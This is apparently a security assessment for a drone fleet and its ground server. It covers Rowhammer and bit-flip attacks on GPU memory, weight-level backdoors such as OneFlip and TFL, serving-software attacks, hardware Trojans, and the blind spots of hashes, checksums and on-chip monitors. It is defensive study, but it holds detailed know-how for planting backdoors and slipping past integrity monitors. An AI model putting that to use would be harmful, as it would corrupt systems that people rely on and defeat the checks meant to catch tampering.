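*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show Rowhammer on a graphics card's own memory. The team hammered four banks (separate sections of a memory chip) on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, and found eight bit flips. One flip in a well-chosen weight was enough to ruin an image classifier, but ECC could correct all eight. The team tested few cards because manufacturers solder the memory in place, so each new sample means buying another expensive GPU.

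Hu and colleagues produced flips in sixteen of the seventeen RTX A6000s they tested, which ruled out one weak card as the explanation for the earlier eight flips. Their improved attack averaged 1,032 flips per gigabyte, compared with 44 for the earlier method on the same cards. Results for individual cards ranged from 233 to 4,051, so a buyer who finds few flips on one card has learned little about others of the same model.

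The same study also showed a new way for an attacker to use a bit flip. A GPU translates each program's addresses into physical locations using page tables, which it keeps in its own memory. One flipped bit in a page table can give the attacker's program access to another page table, and the program can then grant itself access to any part of memory. In 100 trials, Hu and colleagues took an average of 63 seconds to flip a prepared bit and reach all the memory of the host computer, which contains the card. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues reached host memory by a similar route and flipped bits on an RTX 3060, a widely used desktop card. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* reports that they produced 1,171 flips on that card.

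Both attacks reach host memory only if the machine's input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) is off. A graphics card can read and write main memory without going through the processor, and the IOMMU limits the card to the areas that the operating system has assigned to it. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gained full control of the host with the IOMMU on by corrupting data that the card was allowed to write and that Nvidia's driver trusted.

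*GPUBreach* also suggests a possible source for the forecaster's copy of the detector's weights, which is missing from the draft threat model. Lin and colleagues took over the GPU's page tables and then read a language model's weights out of GPU memory. If the forecaster could do the same, which is perhaps possible, the contractor would not need a break-in or a test copy to get the weights.

All of these attacks ran with ECC off. This is realistic, since *GPUBreach* found two cloud providers that offered such cards with ECC off by default. Owners also have a reason to leave it off, because ECC takes up 6.25% of an A6000's memory and can slow the card by up to 10%, according to *GPUHammer*.

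GPUThor, which the same University of Toronto group announced in August 2026, produced far more bit flips. Earlier attacks activated decoy rows about as often as the rows beside the target. Lin and colleagues found that the refresh defence on these cards acts much less often than researchers had assumed, so they could concentrate activations on the rows beside the target.

| Attack | Cards with flips | Flips per gigabyte on an RTX A6000 | Furthest result |
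|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | Ruined a model's accuracy, ECC off |
| GeForge | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | 18 | Host memory, ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | Control of the host, ECC off, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | Host memory, ECC and IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the host, ECC on |

GPUThor's headline figure of up to 23,500 times more flips partly reflects a difference in hardware. It compares the new attack on an A5000 with the 2025 attack on an A6000, and the A5000 is more prone to flips. When Lin and colleagues ran both attacks on the same cards, the new attack still produced 143 to 2,602 times more flips. On their A6000 with ECC off, the time to find a usable flip and take control fell from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes.

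The number of flips matters so much for ECC because it determines how often two flips share a block. If n flips land at random among N blocks, about n²/2N pairs will share a block. One bank of an A6000 has about 8.4 million 16-byte blocks. At the 2025 yield of two flips per bank, there would be one shared block in roughly four million banks, so ECC appeared to be a complete defence. GPUThor's 14,311 flips per bank should give about 12 shared blocks per bank, and Lin and colleagues found an average of 13.

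### What GPUThor did with error correction on

Lin and colleagues tested the attack with ECC enabled only on the A6000 in their own laboratory, where they gained full control of the host. They rented the other three cards, the A4000, A4500 and A5000, from a cloud provider that did not let them enable ECC. Two press reports contradict the paper. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reported that the attack takes control of the host on all four cards with ECC enabled. Enoch Root (2026), in Kaspersky's *GPUThor*, wrote that the researchers could not demonstrate arbitrary code execution at all.

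The numbers in the press also differ because the paper changed. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) described an August version, which reported 11 errors that ECC detected but could not correct and one silent error, all from one bank. The later version covers four banks and reports 94 uncorrectable errors, about one per hour of hammering, but still only one silent error. The 387 double flips came from runs with ECC off, although The Next Web attributed them to runs with ECC on.

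The silent error matters most to an assessor. Three bits flipped in one block, ECC wrongly changed a fourth while trying to correct the error, and the attacker's program kept running. Lin and colleagues took over the host this way even with the IOMMU on. They could also use some of the 94 uncorrectable errors, because the card kept running programs for about 10 milliseconds after detecting one. Twenty-six of these errors were in a suitable place, but this version of the attack worked only with the IOMMU off. Preparation took about four days, and the attack took under two minutes.

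One team has defeated ECC and the IOMMU together, on one card, with a single triple bit flip. This proves that the combination can fail, but one case is too few to usefully estimate how often it would. Another A6000 might yield ten such flips in a week or none in a month. An assessor should record the threat as demonstrated and assume that an attacker needs several days of uninterrupted computing on the target card.

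Crashing the card is much easier. On these workstation models, a single uncorrectable error stops every program and leaves the GPU unusable until someone resets it. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, their card also reported that it was eligible for replacement. If the forecaster did this to the ground server, the staff would probably assume the card was faulty and order another, and the attack could start again on the new one.

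### Which memory and which cards researchers have tested

| Card | Memory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Flips on 16 of 17 cards in *GDDRHammer*; ECC defeated on one card in *GPUThor* |
| RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 | GDDR6 | Flips; not tested with ECC on |
| RTX 3060 | GDDR6 | Flips |
| A10 (data centre) | GDDR6 | No flips |
| L4 and L40 (data centre), RTX Ada workstation cards, RTX 4090 | Newer GDDR6 or GDDR6X | No flips |
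| A30 (data centre) | HBM2 | No flips |
| A100 (data centre) | HBM | No flips with the 2025 attack; GPUThor not tried |
| H100 (data centre), RTX 5090 | HBM3, GDDR7 | Not tested in these studies |

The results with no flips are only limited evidence that those cards are safe. For most of them, Lin and colleagues hammered only one gigabyte of memory, using patterns they had developed on other models. They suggest that the cards may have a different refresh defence that needs a more sophisticated attack, or may not be vulnerable at all. Early tests understated the A6000's vulnerability, as the number of known flips rose from eight to tens of thousands in about a year without any change to the hardware.

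The type of memory alone also doesn't establish whether a GPU is vulnerable. The A10 has GDDR6, like the vulnerable workstation cards, but showed no bit flips. No attack on a GPU has so far caused flips in HBM, the memory stacked beside the processor in data-centre cards, but Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that found the Rowhammer effect in HBM2 chips.

According to the GPUThor paper, the A100 can confine an uncorrectable error to the program that triggered it, but its ECC would still miscorrect a triple bit flip. This is a narrower claim than the report, relayed by The Next Web, that GPUThor can still take over an A100. Nobody has published a triple bit flip, or any other bit flip, on an A100.

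The Next Web also wrote that the researchers found no bit flips on GDDR7, but their paper lists no GDDR7 card among those tested. The paper notes that GDDR7 and HBM3 support error correction inside the memory chip, and that similar protection in DDR5 has failed against multiple flips.

### Nvidia's advice before and after

In July 2025 Nvidia responded to GPUHammer with a notice recommending ECC. Enabling ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", Nvidia said, as quoted by The Hacker News, and this was correct for the attack that existed at the time. The advice covered many products besides the card in the experiment. Rankiteo (2025), relaying a report in The Register, lists products from seven families, including Jetson, Nvidia's line of small computers for robots and other embedded devices.

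OSG (2026), a network of shared research computers, summarised Nvidia's August 2026 notice for its members. Nvidia no longer relies on ECC alone and now recommends combining it with an IOMMU that is actually enforcing its limits. It recommends data-centre products where an owner needs higher assurance. It also advises owners to review who shares each GPU and to watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and row remapping, in which the card replaces a faulty row with a spare. A driver update does not fully fix the problem.

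The advice to watch error counts is sensible but has gaps. Lin and colleagues found that the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and that a silent triple flip does not trigger row remapping. The card counts such a flip as a corrected error, so a monitoring program that treats corrected errors as harmless would dismiss the most dangerous event on the machine as routine.

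The team planned to publish its attack code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web. A threat model written now should assume that attackers have the code, and should not count the difficulty of developing the attack as a protection.

### Faults in the processor itself

An attacker can also make a processor calculate wrongly. A processor works in steps set by a clock, and within each step the signals need time to settle before the circuit stores them. An attacker can briefly drop the supply voltage, which slows the signals (voltage glitching), or trigger a clock tick early, which gives them less time to settle (clock glitching). Either way, the chip may store a result before it is ready.

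Glitching usually requires equipment connected to the circuit board, which puts it in profile A3, device capture. CLKSCREW and Plundervolt were exceptions because they worked from software. An assessor should therefore find out which programs on a machine can change the processor's voltage or clock speed. On a shared server, an ordinary program should not be able to change either.

Electromagnetic fault injection uses a small coil, typically held within millimetres of the chip, to induce a current in the chip's wiring. A laser can disturb a few chosen transistors by freeing electric charge in a tiny area of silicon. The light has to reach the silicon, so the attacker normally opens the chip's package first, and laser attacks therefore mostly belong to A4, laboratory access. A smuggler with a transmitter may disturb the camera's cable but has no comparable way to place a precise fault inside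 the processor of a passing aircraft.

These faults also tend to be brief. A wrong multiplication affects only the image being processed, whereas a flipped weight remains in memory. To hide a truck for a minute, an attacker would have to keep the equipment attached and repeat the fault on image after image.

For that reason, fault injection on a captured aircraft is mainly a way to steal keys and model weights that help with attacks on the other thirty-nine. An attacker gains nothing by making the captured aircraft's detector fail, because it will not fly another patrol. A well-timed fault may expose the keys and weights by making the processor skip a signature check or unlock a debug connection.

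Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to cause a fault. A hostile program that gains control of an accelerator's commands can copy or overwrite data anywhere in the machine if the accelerator has unchecked access to system memory. On servers, the IOMMU is meant to prevent this. Embedded boards may have an equivalent under another name, or none, so the assessor has to ask about every component that can access memory directly, including the camera interface and the radio.

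### Questions for the ground station and the aircraft

Six questions cover most of what an assessor needs to know. The answers below assume the ground server has an RTX A6000 with default settings and the aircraft carries an embedded board with LPDDR4 memory.

| Question | Ground server | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Is the hardware shared? | Yes, with the map-making program and the maintenance forecaster | No, the accelerator runs only the detector |
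| Which memory does it use? | GDDR6, on a model that researchers have repeatedly attacked | LPDDR4, a vulnerable type, but nobody has tested this board |
| Is ECC on? | No | Unknown; the board's manufacturer has to confirm that it exists and is on |
| Who can run code on it? | The service, two contractors, and anyone who can exploit a bug in their programs | Whoever holds the key that signs updates |
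| Who can touch it? | Staff with access to the guarded room | Ground crew, the repair depot, and an enemy after a crash |
| Are error counts watched? | No | Not in flight; maintainers could read them after landing |

The ground server is at serious risk. The forecaster can run code on its card, and with ECC off, GPUThor can exploit that card in about a minute without anyone seeing the errors. The guarded room does not help, because the attack is carried out through software. If the service turns on ECC and the IOMMU, the attacker needs days and a rare triple bit flip, and the search leaves corrected errors that an alert operator could notice. Moving the contractors' programs to another machine would remove their access to the detector's memory.

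More people can often run code on a machine than have user accounts on it. According to The Next Web, a downloaded model or software package can also bring untrusted code onto a GPU. A library that the forecaster loads during an update can do the same on the ground server.

Rowhammer is a much smaller concern for the aircraft, even though its memory may be easier to disturb, because no other program runs beside the detector. To install one, an attacker would need the signing key, and with that key they could install a detector that ignores trucks. The assessor should instead spend the time on physical access, especially what an attacker could learn from a wreck and what someone at a repair depot could change.

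Error counts are still worth collecting from the aircraft. Cosmic radiation, which grows stronger with altitude, will also flip some bits, so a count above zero means little by itself. But maintainers can compare counts across the forty identical aircraft, which fly similar patrols. An aircraft with far more errors than the rest needs an inspection, whether the cause is an attacker or a failing chip.

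## Working out what a fault does to the model's output

If the maintenance forecaster flips one bit in the ground detector's memory, the detector may stop recognising anything, miss one kind of truck, or show no measurable change. The outcome depends on which bit flips, how the model stores its numbers and how much the attacker knew when choosing the target.

### What one flipped bit does to a weight

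Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. In the FP16 format, one bit holds the sign, five hold an exponent e and ten hold a fraction f, and an ordinary value equals

± (1 + f) × 2ᵉ⁻¹⁵

A weight of 0.5 is 1 × 2⁻¹, so its exponent field holds 14, or 01110 in binary. If the top bit of that field flips, it becomes 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

Smaller devices often store weights as 8-bit integers (INT8), which run from −128 to 127. The top bit is worth −128, and the other seven together add between 0 and 127. The number 5 is 00000101, so flipping its top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. The software multiplies these integers by a fixed scale to get the real weights. With a scale of 0.01, the flip changes the weight from 0.05 to −1.23.

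| Format | Original weight | Lowest bit flips | Most damaging bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 32,768 |
| BF16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits | 0.5 | 0.5039 | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| INT8 | 5 | 4 | −123 |

A single bit flip can move an INT8 weight by at most 128 steps, whereas the FP16 weight grew 65,536-fold. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, therefore consider INT8 models more robust and expect attacks on them to need more flips. They also note that flipping the top exponent bit of a BF16 weight can produce infinity, which may cause errors in the computation. An attacker who wants to stay hidden will avoid that bit.

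Even in FP16, most flips do little. An attacker who hits a random bit of a weight has one chance in sixteen of hitting the top exponent bit. Trained weights nearly always lie between −2 and 2, where that bit is 0, so the attacker also needs a memory cell that flips from 0 to 1. The effect also depends on the weight's sign. In a unit that outputs max(0, sum), if a weight of 0.5 becomes 32,768, an input of 0.8 adds about 26,000 to the sum, which can overwhelm the other values in later layers. If the weight was −0.5 and becomes −32,768, the same input makes the unit output 0. The model then loses one unit out of many thousands, and its output may barely change.

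GPUHammer flipped a single bit in an FP16 weight of an image classifier and cut the classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The classifier chose among 1,000 categories, so random guessing would also achieve 0.1%. The GPUHammer team described such damage as "catastrophic brain damage", according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*.

An older experiment on 8-bit weights, cited in *BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026), reached the same result with more flips. The attack flipped 13 of the 93 million bits in ResNet-18, a small image classifier, and cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. The ratio of thirteen flips to one fits the arithmetic, but it doesn't measure how much safer INT8 is, because the two experiments used different models and search methods.

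A larger model is not necessarily safer. Guo and colleagues cite an attack called SBFA that severely damaged Qwen3-14B, a language model with about 14 billion weights, by flipping a single bit. An assessor should therefore record a model's number format in the threat model and give little weight to its size.

### Errors that the attacker chooses

If a fault makes a detector draw boxes on empty fields or stop drawing them altogether, somebody will notice within a patrol or two, but a detector that fails only on trucks with a certain mark could stay in service for months.

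OneFlip, by Li, Meng and colleagues of George Mason University (2025), produces this kind of error in image classifiers by flipping one bit. The attacker needs a full copy of the weights. They search the final layer of that copy for a weight that a single flip would increase moderately, for example from 0.75 to 1.5. This weight connects one internal feature of the image to the category the attacker wants. They then compute a small visual pattern, the trigger, that makes that feature respond very strongly.

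Suppose the feature has a value of 0.1 on an ordinary image. The flip changes its contribution to the category's score from 0.075 to 0.15, which rarely affects the result. If the attacker shows the trigger to the camera and this raises the feature to 10, the flip changes the contribution from 7.5 to 15, which may be enough to give the category the highest score.

Li and colleagues tested four image datasets and several kinds of model, including a vision transformer. On average, the altered models put 99.6% of images with the trigger in the attacker's category, while their accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06%. In a test with 10,000 images, that drop would mean about six extra mistakes. The 99.6% measures how the altered model behaves, not how often an attacker could flip the right bit. The tests also did not cover a detector, which has to find vehicles as well as name them, so the result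 is only suggestive for the border fleet.

TFL attacks language models in a similar way, but without a visual trigger. The attacker picks a question, a false answer, and some related questions that the model should still answer correctly. A search then selects bits to flip one at a time, scoring each candidate by how much it promotes the false answer and how little it harms unrelated tasks. The search stops when the false answer appears or after 50 rounds. In one example, the altered model gives William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answers the related questions correctly. Guo and colleagues report success with fewer than 50 flips on models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

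Researchers have also shown that bit flips can weaken a language model's safeguards against harmful requests.

### Correct answers that arrive too late

A fault can also change the program that runs the model, leaving the weights intact. Suppose the armed service adds a language model to the ground server so that several units can ask questions about past patrols. Such models usually run on a GPU, but code on the server's main processor selects which prepared version of the program to use and when to send work to the GPU. That code sits in ordinary computer memory.

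*JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) flipped single bits in this code, each flip reversing one yes-or-no decision. Some reversals withheld or misdirected work meant for the GPU, and the model wrote gibberish. Others sent every request down a slower route that still gave the correct answer.

The hard part was finding useful decisions among 36,861 candidates. The team ranked them by their likely effect on the GPU's work and tested the top twenty for each goal. Five flips corrupted the model's output and ten slowed the model down. The attacker needs to know PyTorch, widely used AI software whose source code is public, but not the model. Several of the flips worked on more than one model.

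Wang and colleagues then used Rowhammer to carry out the attack on real memory against four language models. The models' answers stayed identical but took 97 to 125 times as long. If the ground detector slowed down by a factor of 100, 20,000 images at a tenth of a second each would take over two days instead of 33 minutes, so the detections would be correct but too late to be useful. The experiments did not include a vehicle detector, but the same kind of code would run one if the armed service compiles its models in this way.

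The advice to turn on ECC on the graphics card does not cover JITterFlip, because the flip happens in the main processor's memory. That memory needs its own error correction.

*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes a language model keep writing when it would normally stop. It works on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), a router scores the experts and runs only the few with the highest scores. Lin and colleagues found that a small group of experts becomes unusually active when the model is about to stop. Flipping a few bits in the router's weights makes the router skip those experts, so the model continues until it hits a length limit. The attacker needs the model's weights, which are public for the models in the study.

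The largest increases in answer length came when Lin and colleagues switched off experts by hand, as an upper bound on what bit flips could achieve. Across four models, switching off fewer than four experts on average made answers about 60 times as long. They also capped answers at 1,024 tokens, so an answer could grow 60-fold only if it normally had about 17 tokens or fewer. A 500-token patrol report could at most double under that cap. Longer answers would still be a problem where a user pays by the token or other units are waiting for the model.

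### One user's data in another user's answer

A language model stores intermediate results for the text so far in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Popular serving software such as vLLM divides this cache into numbered blocks and keeps a table of which blocks belong to each request.

Suppose one unit's request uses blocks 4 and 6. In binary, 6 is 110. If the last bit of that entry flips, it becomes 111, or 7. If block 7 holds another unit's request, the model reads that text as part of the first unit's request. The system won't necessarily crash, because 7 is a valid block number.

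*BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026) uses this effect in two ways. A flip in the attacker's row of the table can bring a victim's private text into the attacker's answer, which happened on all seven models tested. A flip in the victim's row lets the attacker's text steer the victim's answer. Across 248 medical scenarios, between 5.2% and 41.1% of the answers recommended less urgent care yet still seemed to fit the patient's question. Other language models judged both the urgency and the fit, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

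The team carried out both attacks on vLLM with real Rowhammer flips, and emulated them in software on two other serving programs, SGLang and Sonar. The maintainers of vLLM and Sonar confirmed the flaw and proposed patches that check whether a block belongs to the request. On the ground server, an attack like this could show one unit the details of an operation it is not cleared to see.

| Attack | Flips | What the attacker must know | Real memory or simulation |
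|---|---|---|---|
| OneFlip | 1 | All the weights | Designed for Rowhammer; the 99.6% describes the altered model |
| TFL | Fewer than 50 | All the weights | Real flips in computer memory, according to the BlockJack team |
| JITterFlip | 1 | The public PyTorch code | Real flips in computer memory |
| Groundhog | A few | All the weights | Probably simulated; it ran on A100 cards, where nobody has published a flip |
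| BlockJack | 1 | How the serving software assigns blocks | Real flips for vLLM, simulated for SGLang and Sonar |

An attack becomes much harder as the number of bit flips it needs grows. JITterFlip explains that a weak memory cell is useful only if it sits at the same position within its page as the target bit and flips in the right direction. A standard page has 32,768 bits and a flip can go in either of two directions, so only about one weak cell in 65,000 suits a given target. An attack with one flip needs one match and may have several targets to choose from, while TFL may need dozens of matches at once. JITterFlip and BlockJack are therefore more worrying for the ground server, especially as neither requires the weights.

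### The research behind CNN's report of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 CNN reported that attackers can tamper with AI hardware so that chatbots give dangerous answers (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). The research came from Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware protection. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the demonstration as a partnership with Nvidia.

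Eclypsium remotely changed a model's weights, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. One altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and another advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. Each attack could take less than a minute, and the user would notice nothing.

This threat differs from Rowhammer because the attacker already controls something with permission to write to the model's memory. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, lists the operating system, firmware, memory controllers and management processors among the components that could be abused, and names the host machine as the easiest target. ECC does not help because the memory computes fresh check bits for every ordinary write, so a malicious weight is stored with correct ones.

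Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block them. The reply is partly reasonable, because Eclypsium showed what an intruder can do after gaining privileged access, and the forecaster on the ground server does not start with such access. But GPUBreach and GPUThor, the attacks that took control of a host computer, show how an ordinary program might obtain it. An attacker with privileged access no longer needs a weak memory cell for each weight and can make as many changes as TFL requires.

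### Hashes and test images

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one bit of the file almost certainly changes the hash, so the ground server can check the hash of the detector's file against a recorded one before loading it. This catches a corrupted or substituted file but misses any change made after the check. *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes Eclypsium, which calls the difference between the verified file and the weights in use an "integrity gap".

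The server can narrow the gap by hashing the weights in GPU memory at intervals. A detector with 50 million FP16 weights has 100 megabytes of them, which a modern processor can hash in well under a second. The software often rearranges weights when it loads them, so this check needs its own reference hash. It still misses faults in the program code, the cache or the processor, and any change to the weights that the attacker reverses before the next check. An intruder who controls the operating system can also make the hashing program report the expected value.

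Another check is to run stored test images through the detector and compare its outputs with the known answers. This tests the whole computation and will catch a general collapse in accuracy almost at once, but it is poor at catching rare errors. If a fault spoils a fraction p of images, n random test images will all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a fault that spoils one image in a thousand, 1,000 test images will miss it about 37% of the time. They will practically never catch OneFlip's chosen error, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

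Comparing scores as well as labels makes the test much more sensitive. In the OneFlip illustration, raising the feature's contribution from 0.075 to 0.15 changed the score by 0.075 but left the label the same. The comparison needs a small tolerance because a GPU may add floating-point numbers in a different order on each run, which can change the rounding.

### Monitors on the chip

BARE-AI is a design for circuits that monitor the model's activations while it runs. Counters inside the accelerator record statistics for each layer, such as the share of activations that are zero and how often extreme values occur. A small classifier on the chip compares these statistics with normal behaviour. If it raises an alarm, the system identifies the layers that have shifted most and moves their unusual weights towards each layer's normal values.

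In tests, Rahaman and colleagues detected attacks with up to 98% accuracy on vision models and 74% to 95% on language models. The repairs brought vision models close to their original accuracy but only partly restored language models. The team estimates that the monitor uses less than 3% extra energy and 4% extra chip area, and slows inference by about 10%. These estimates come from a circuit design synthesised for an older, 28-nanometre manufacturing process.

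For a patrol aircraft, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. If an aircraft checks 10,000 images per patrol, a false alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about ten false alarms on every flight, and the crew would soon ignore the alarms.

Rahaman and colleagues also state that bit-flip attacks leave no visible trace in the distribution of weights. This is hard to reconcile with their repair method, which detects weights far from the layer's average. A weight of 32,768 would stand out among values below 2, but the changes OneFlip relies on, such as an increase from 0.75 to 1.5, might be hard to see.

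The monitor would also miss JITterFlip's slow but correct answers, because the activations are normal. It may miss BlockJack because the model is processing ordinary text, even though that text belongs to someone else. The armed service can't add the circuits to an accelerator it has already bought.

### Checksums on the arithmetic

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying a matrix of weights W by a list of inputs x. A checksum can test each multiplication at little cost. Take

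W = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and x = (5, 6)

The accelerator computes 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17 and 3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39. The outputs add up to 56.

The second route uses the matrix's column sums, 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6, which the owner computed earlier from a trusted copy. Multiplying these by the inputs gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56, the same result as the first route.

If the lowest bit of the weight 4 flips, the weight becomes 5. The second output is then 3 × 5 + 5 × 6 = 45, and the outputs add up to 62. The stored column sums still give 56, and the mismatch reveals the fault. The stored sums therefore need their own protection, because software that recomputed them from the corrupted weights would get 62 both ways and miss the fault.

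For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the main computation takes a million multiplications and the check adds a thousand. Running the model twice doubles the work and can still miss a flipped weight, because both runs may read the same wrong value from memory.

A checksum misses changes that cancel out. If the weight 2 becomes 6 and the weight 4 becomes 0, each through a single flip, the second column still adds up to 6. The outputs are 41 and 15 instead of 17 and 39, but their sum is still 56. A second checksum that counts the second row twice would catch this, since the correct total is 17 + 2 × 39 = 95 and the corrupted one is 41 + 2 × 15 = 71. An attacker who knows both rules could look for changes that satisfy both, but these would require more flips. Secret, random multipliers for the rows make such changes much harder to plan.

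The check can also miss a slight change to a weight, because rounding means floating-point totals rarely agree exactly and the check has to allow a small difference. It covers only the multiplication, so the totals still agree if the inputs are already false, as they are after interference with the camera or when BlockJack supplies another user's data.

Detecting attacks on the serving software requires checking more than the model's calculations. A timer would catch JITterFlip's hundredfold delay, and a count of tokens per answer would flag Groundhog if answers suddenly began to reach the length limit. Wang and colleagues found that JITterFlip evaded two recent defences for language models, FaR and LM-Fix, neither of which covers the code that directs the GPU. The ground server's operators could hash that code in memory as well as the weights, but code that the server compiles as it runs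 has no fixed reference copy for comparison.

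## Assessing malicious circuits built into AI chips

A hash can confirm that an onboard detector's weights are intact in memory, but the accelerator may still compute with different ones. Someone who altered the chip before delivery could make it swap a few weights as it loads them, raise one of the model's scores, or wear out early. Engineers call a hidden malicious circuit a hardware Trojan. Most Trojans have a trigger that activates the circuit and a payload that does the harm.

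The draft threat model already includes a foundry that builds such a circuit into the chips for all forty aircraft. The foundry aims for widespread failure because it finishes the chip before the armed service has trained the detector. An attacker who wants to hide one kind of truck has to work around this delay. Researchers have published several ways to do so, which differ mainly in who has to take part.

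### How engineers classify hardware Trojans

The standard classification has five main headings. Trust-Hub's *Trojan Taxonomy*, from a website where hardware security researchers share test circuits, sets them out.

| Heading | Options | Example for the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of insertion | Specification, design, fabrication, testing, assembly and packaging | A foundry engineer alters the layout before production |
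| Level of design | System, design tools, register-transfer, gate, layout, physical | A vendor hides extra logic in a purchased circuit block |
| Trigger | Always on; internal, such as elapsed time or temperature; external, such as a user's input or a signal from another component | The circuit wakes after 500 hours of operation |
| Effect | Changes the function, degrades performance, leaks information, denies service | The detector misses trucks |
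| Location | Processor, memory, input and output, power supply, clock | The part of the accelerator that fetches weights |

How much an attacker understands of a circuit depends on the level of design they work with. At the register-transfer level, engineers describe the circuit in something close to program code, so a dishonest vendor can see which signals carry weights. A foundry engineer receives the circuit as shapes to be made on silicon, and may have to work out what they do before tampering with them.

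The testing stage differs from the others because an attacker there would typically manipulate the tests to hide an earlier change. Assembly can make a system vulnerable even when every chip is sound, because an unshielded wire on the circuit board may leak signals or let in interference.

Trust-Hub adds a sixth heading for physical characteristics, such as a Trojan's size and how widely its parts are spread. It also separates functional Trojans, which add or remove transistors, from parametric ones, which change existing features such as the thickness of a wire. A parametric Trojan may contain no extra parts for an inspector to find.

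Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2026), a German study of supply chains, sets out four other classifications, including one based on reverse engineering.

The five headings describe the circuit but not the model. For an AI accelerator, an assessor also has to record what the attacker knows about the model and whether the attack requires changing it, because those two facts determine whether the attacker can choose which error occurs.

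### Recognising the target inside the chip

Some earlier designs put the whole attack in hardware. *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) describes one that compares 72 bits from a small patch of the incoming image with a stored pattern. Trying every possible pattern at a billion a second would take about 150,000 years, so a factory test is very unlikely to trigger the Trojan by accident.

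The same precision makes the attack hard to carry out from a roadside. Light, angle and sensor noise change the pixel values every time a camera photographs a truck, so the 72 bits would rarely match. Larger triggers and additional patterns also require a larger circuit.

Other designs look for a pattern in the model's activations, so the attacker has to know the model before the factory makes the chip.

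### Leaving room for weights that come later

*Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hardware Trojan that contains no replacement weights when it leaves the factory, so the attacker doesn't need to know the model when the chip is made. Whoever alters the chip adds a small memory, a circuit that can replace incoming weights, and a way to fill the memory later. Once the device is in service, an attacker obtains the finished model, works out which weights to change and loads the replacements.

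As the accelerator fetches weights from the memory chips beside it, the Trojan compares the address of each fetch with a stored list. When an address matches, the Trojan passes its own weights to the accelerator's internal buffer in place of the real ones. The copy in the memory chips never changes, so its hash stays correct.

The replacement weights create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen pattern in the input. In the experiment, the pattern was a patch on a stop sign, which made the model classify the sign as "right of way". Warnecke and colleagues looked for a unit near the end of the model that the patch could strongly activate, then adjusted weights in the last layer. They penalised every change to keep the set of changes small enough to store in a small hidden memory.

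The smallest set of weight changes turned out to be useless after conversion to the accelerator's 8-bit format. With a patch covering 6.25% of the image, one method needed to change only two weights, but the changes were large. In the 8-bit format, the largest weight sets the scale for the rest. If the largest weight is 1 and the software stores it as 127, a weight of 0.4 becomes 51. If the attacker raises one weight to 4, the software stores that weight as 127, and the same 0.4 becomes 13. In the experiment, two large changes altered 43,739 stored weights in this way. Another method made seven moderate changes, which altered only seven stored weights after conversion.

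The team put the Trojan into a commercial Xilinx accelerator design and ran it on an FPGA, a type of reconfigurable chip. When the Trojan replaced 30 weights, the attack worked on 78.15% of stop signs with the patch, and replacing more raised this only to about 83%. Accuracy on ordinary signs was about 94%, the same as for the converted model without a backdoor. The Trojan enlarged the circuit by 0.24% and did not slow it down.

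Warnecke and colleagues loaded the Trojan's weights by reconfiguring the FPGA and did not build an interface for filling its memory in the field. Anyone who can reconfigure the FPGA could install the whole Trojan without help from a factory. On a chip with fixed circuits, the attacker would need a hidden interface for loading the weights that also escapes notice during normal use. The researchers expect the attack to work on such chips, which is plausible for the swapping circuit, but nobody has demonstrated the complete attack on one.

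The design house, the vendor of a circuit block or the foundry could insert the Trojan into the border fleet's chips. The attacker would need only one wrecked aircraft to obtain the weights, but would then have to load replacement weights into the other aircraft, perhaps through the repair depot or a software update. Working through a depot would let the attacker choose individual aircraft, so a state might sabotage every chip and activate the Trojan in only a few.

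Someone with the update key could install a bad detector directly, but the Trojan leaves the official weights unchanged, so checking them would not reveal it. The Trojan finds its targets by memory address, so a new detector with a different layout would force the attacker to prepare and load new replacements. Light retraining offers less protection. In separate tests on three models, the backdoors still worked on 79% to 92% of images with the patch, on average, after 20 rounds of retraining.

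### Splitting the backdoor between model and chip

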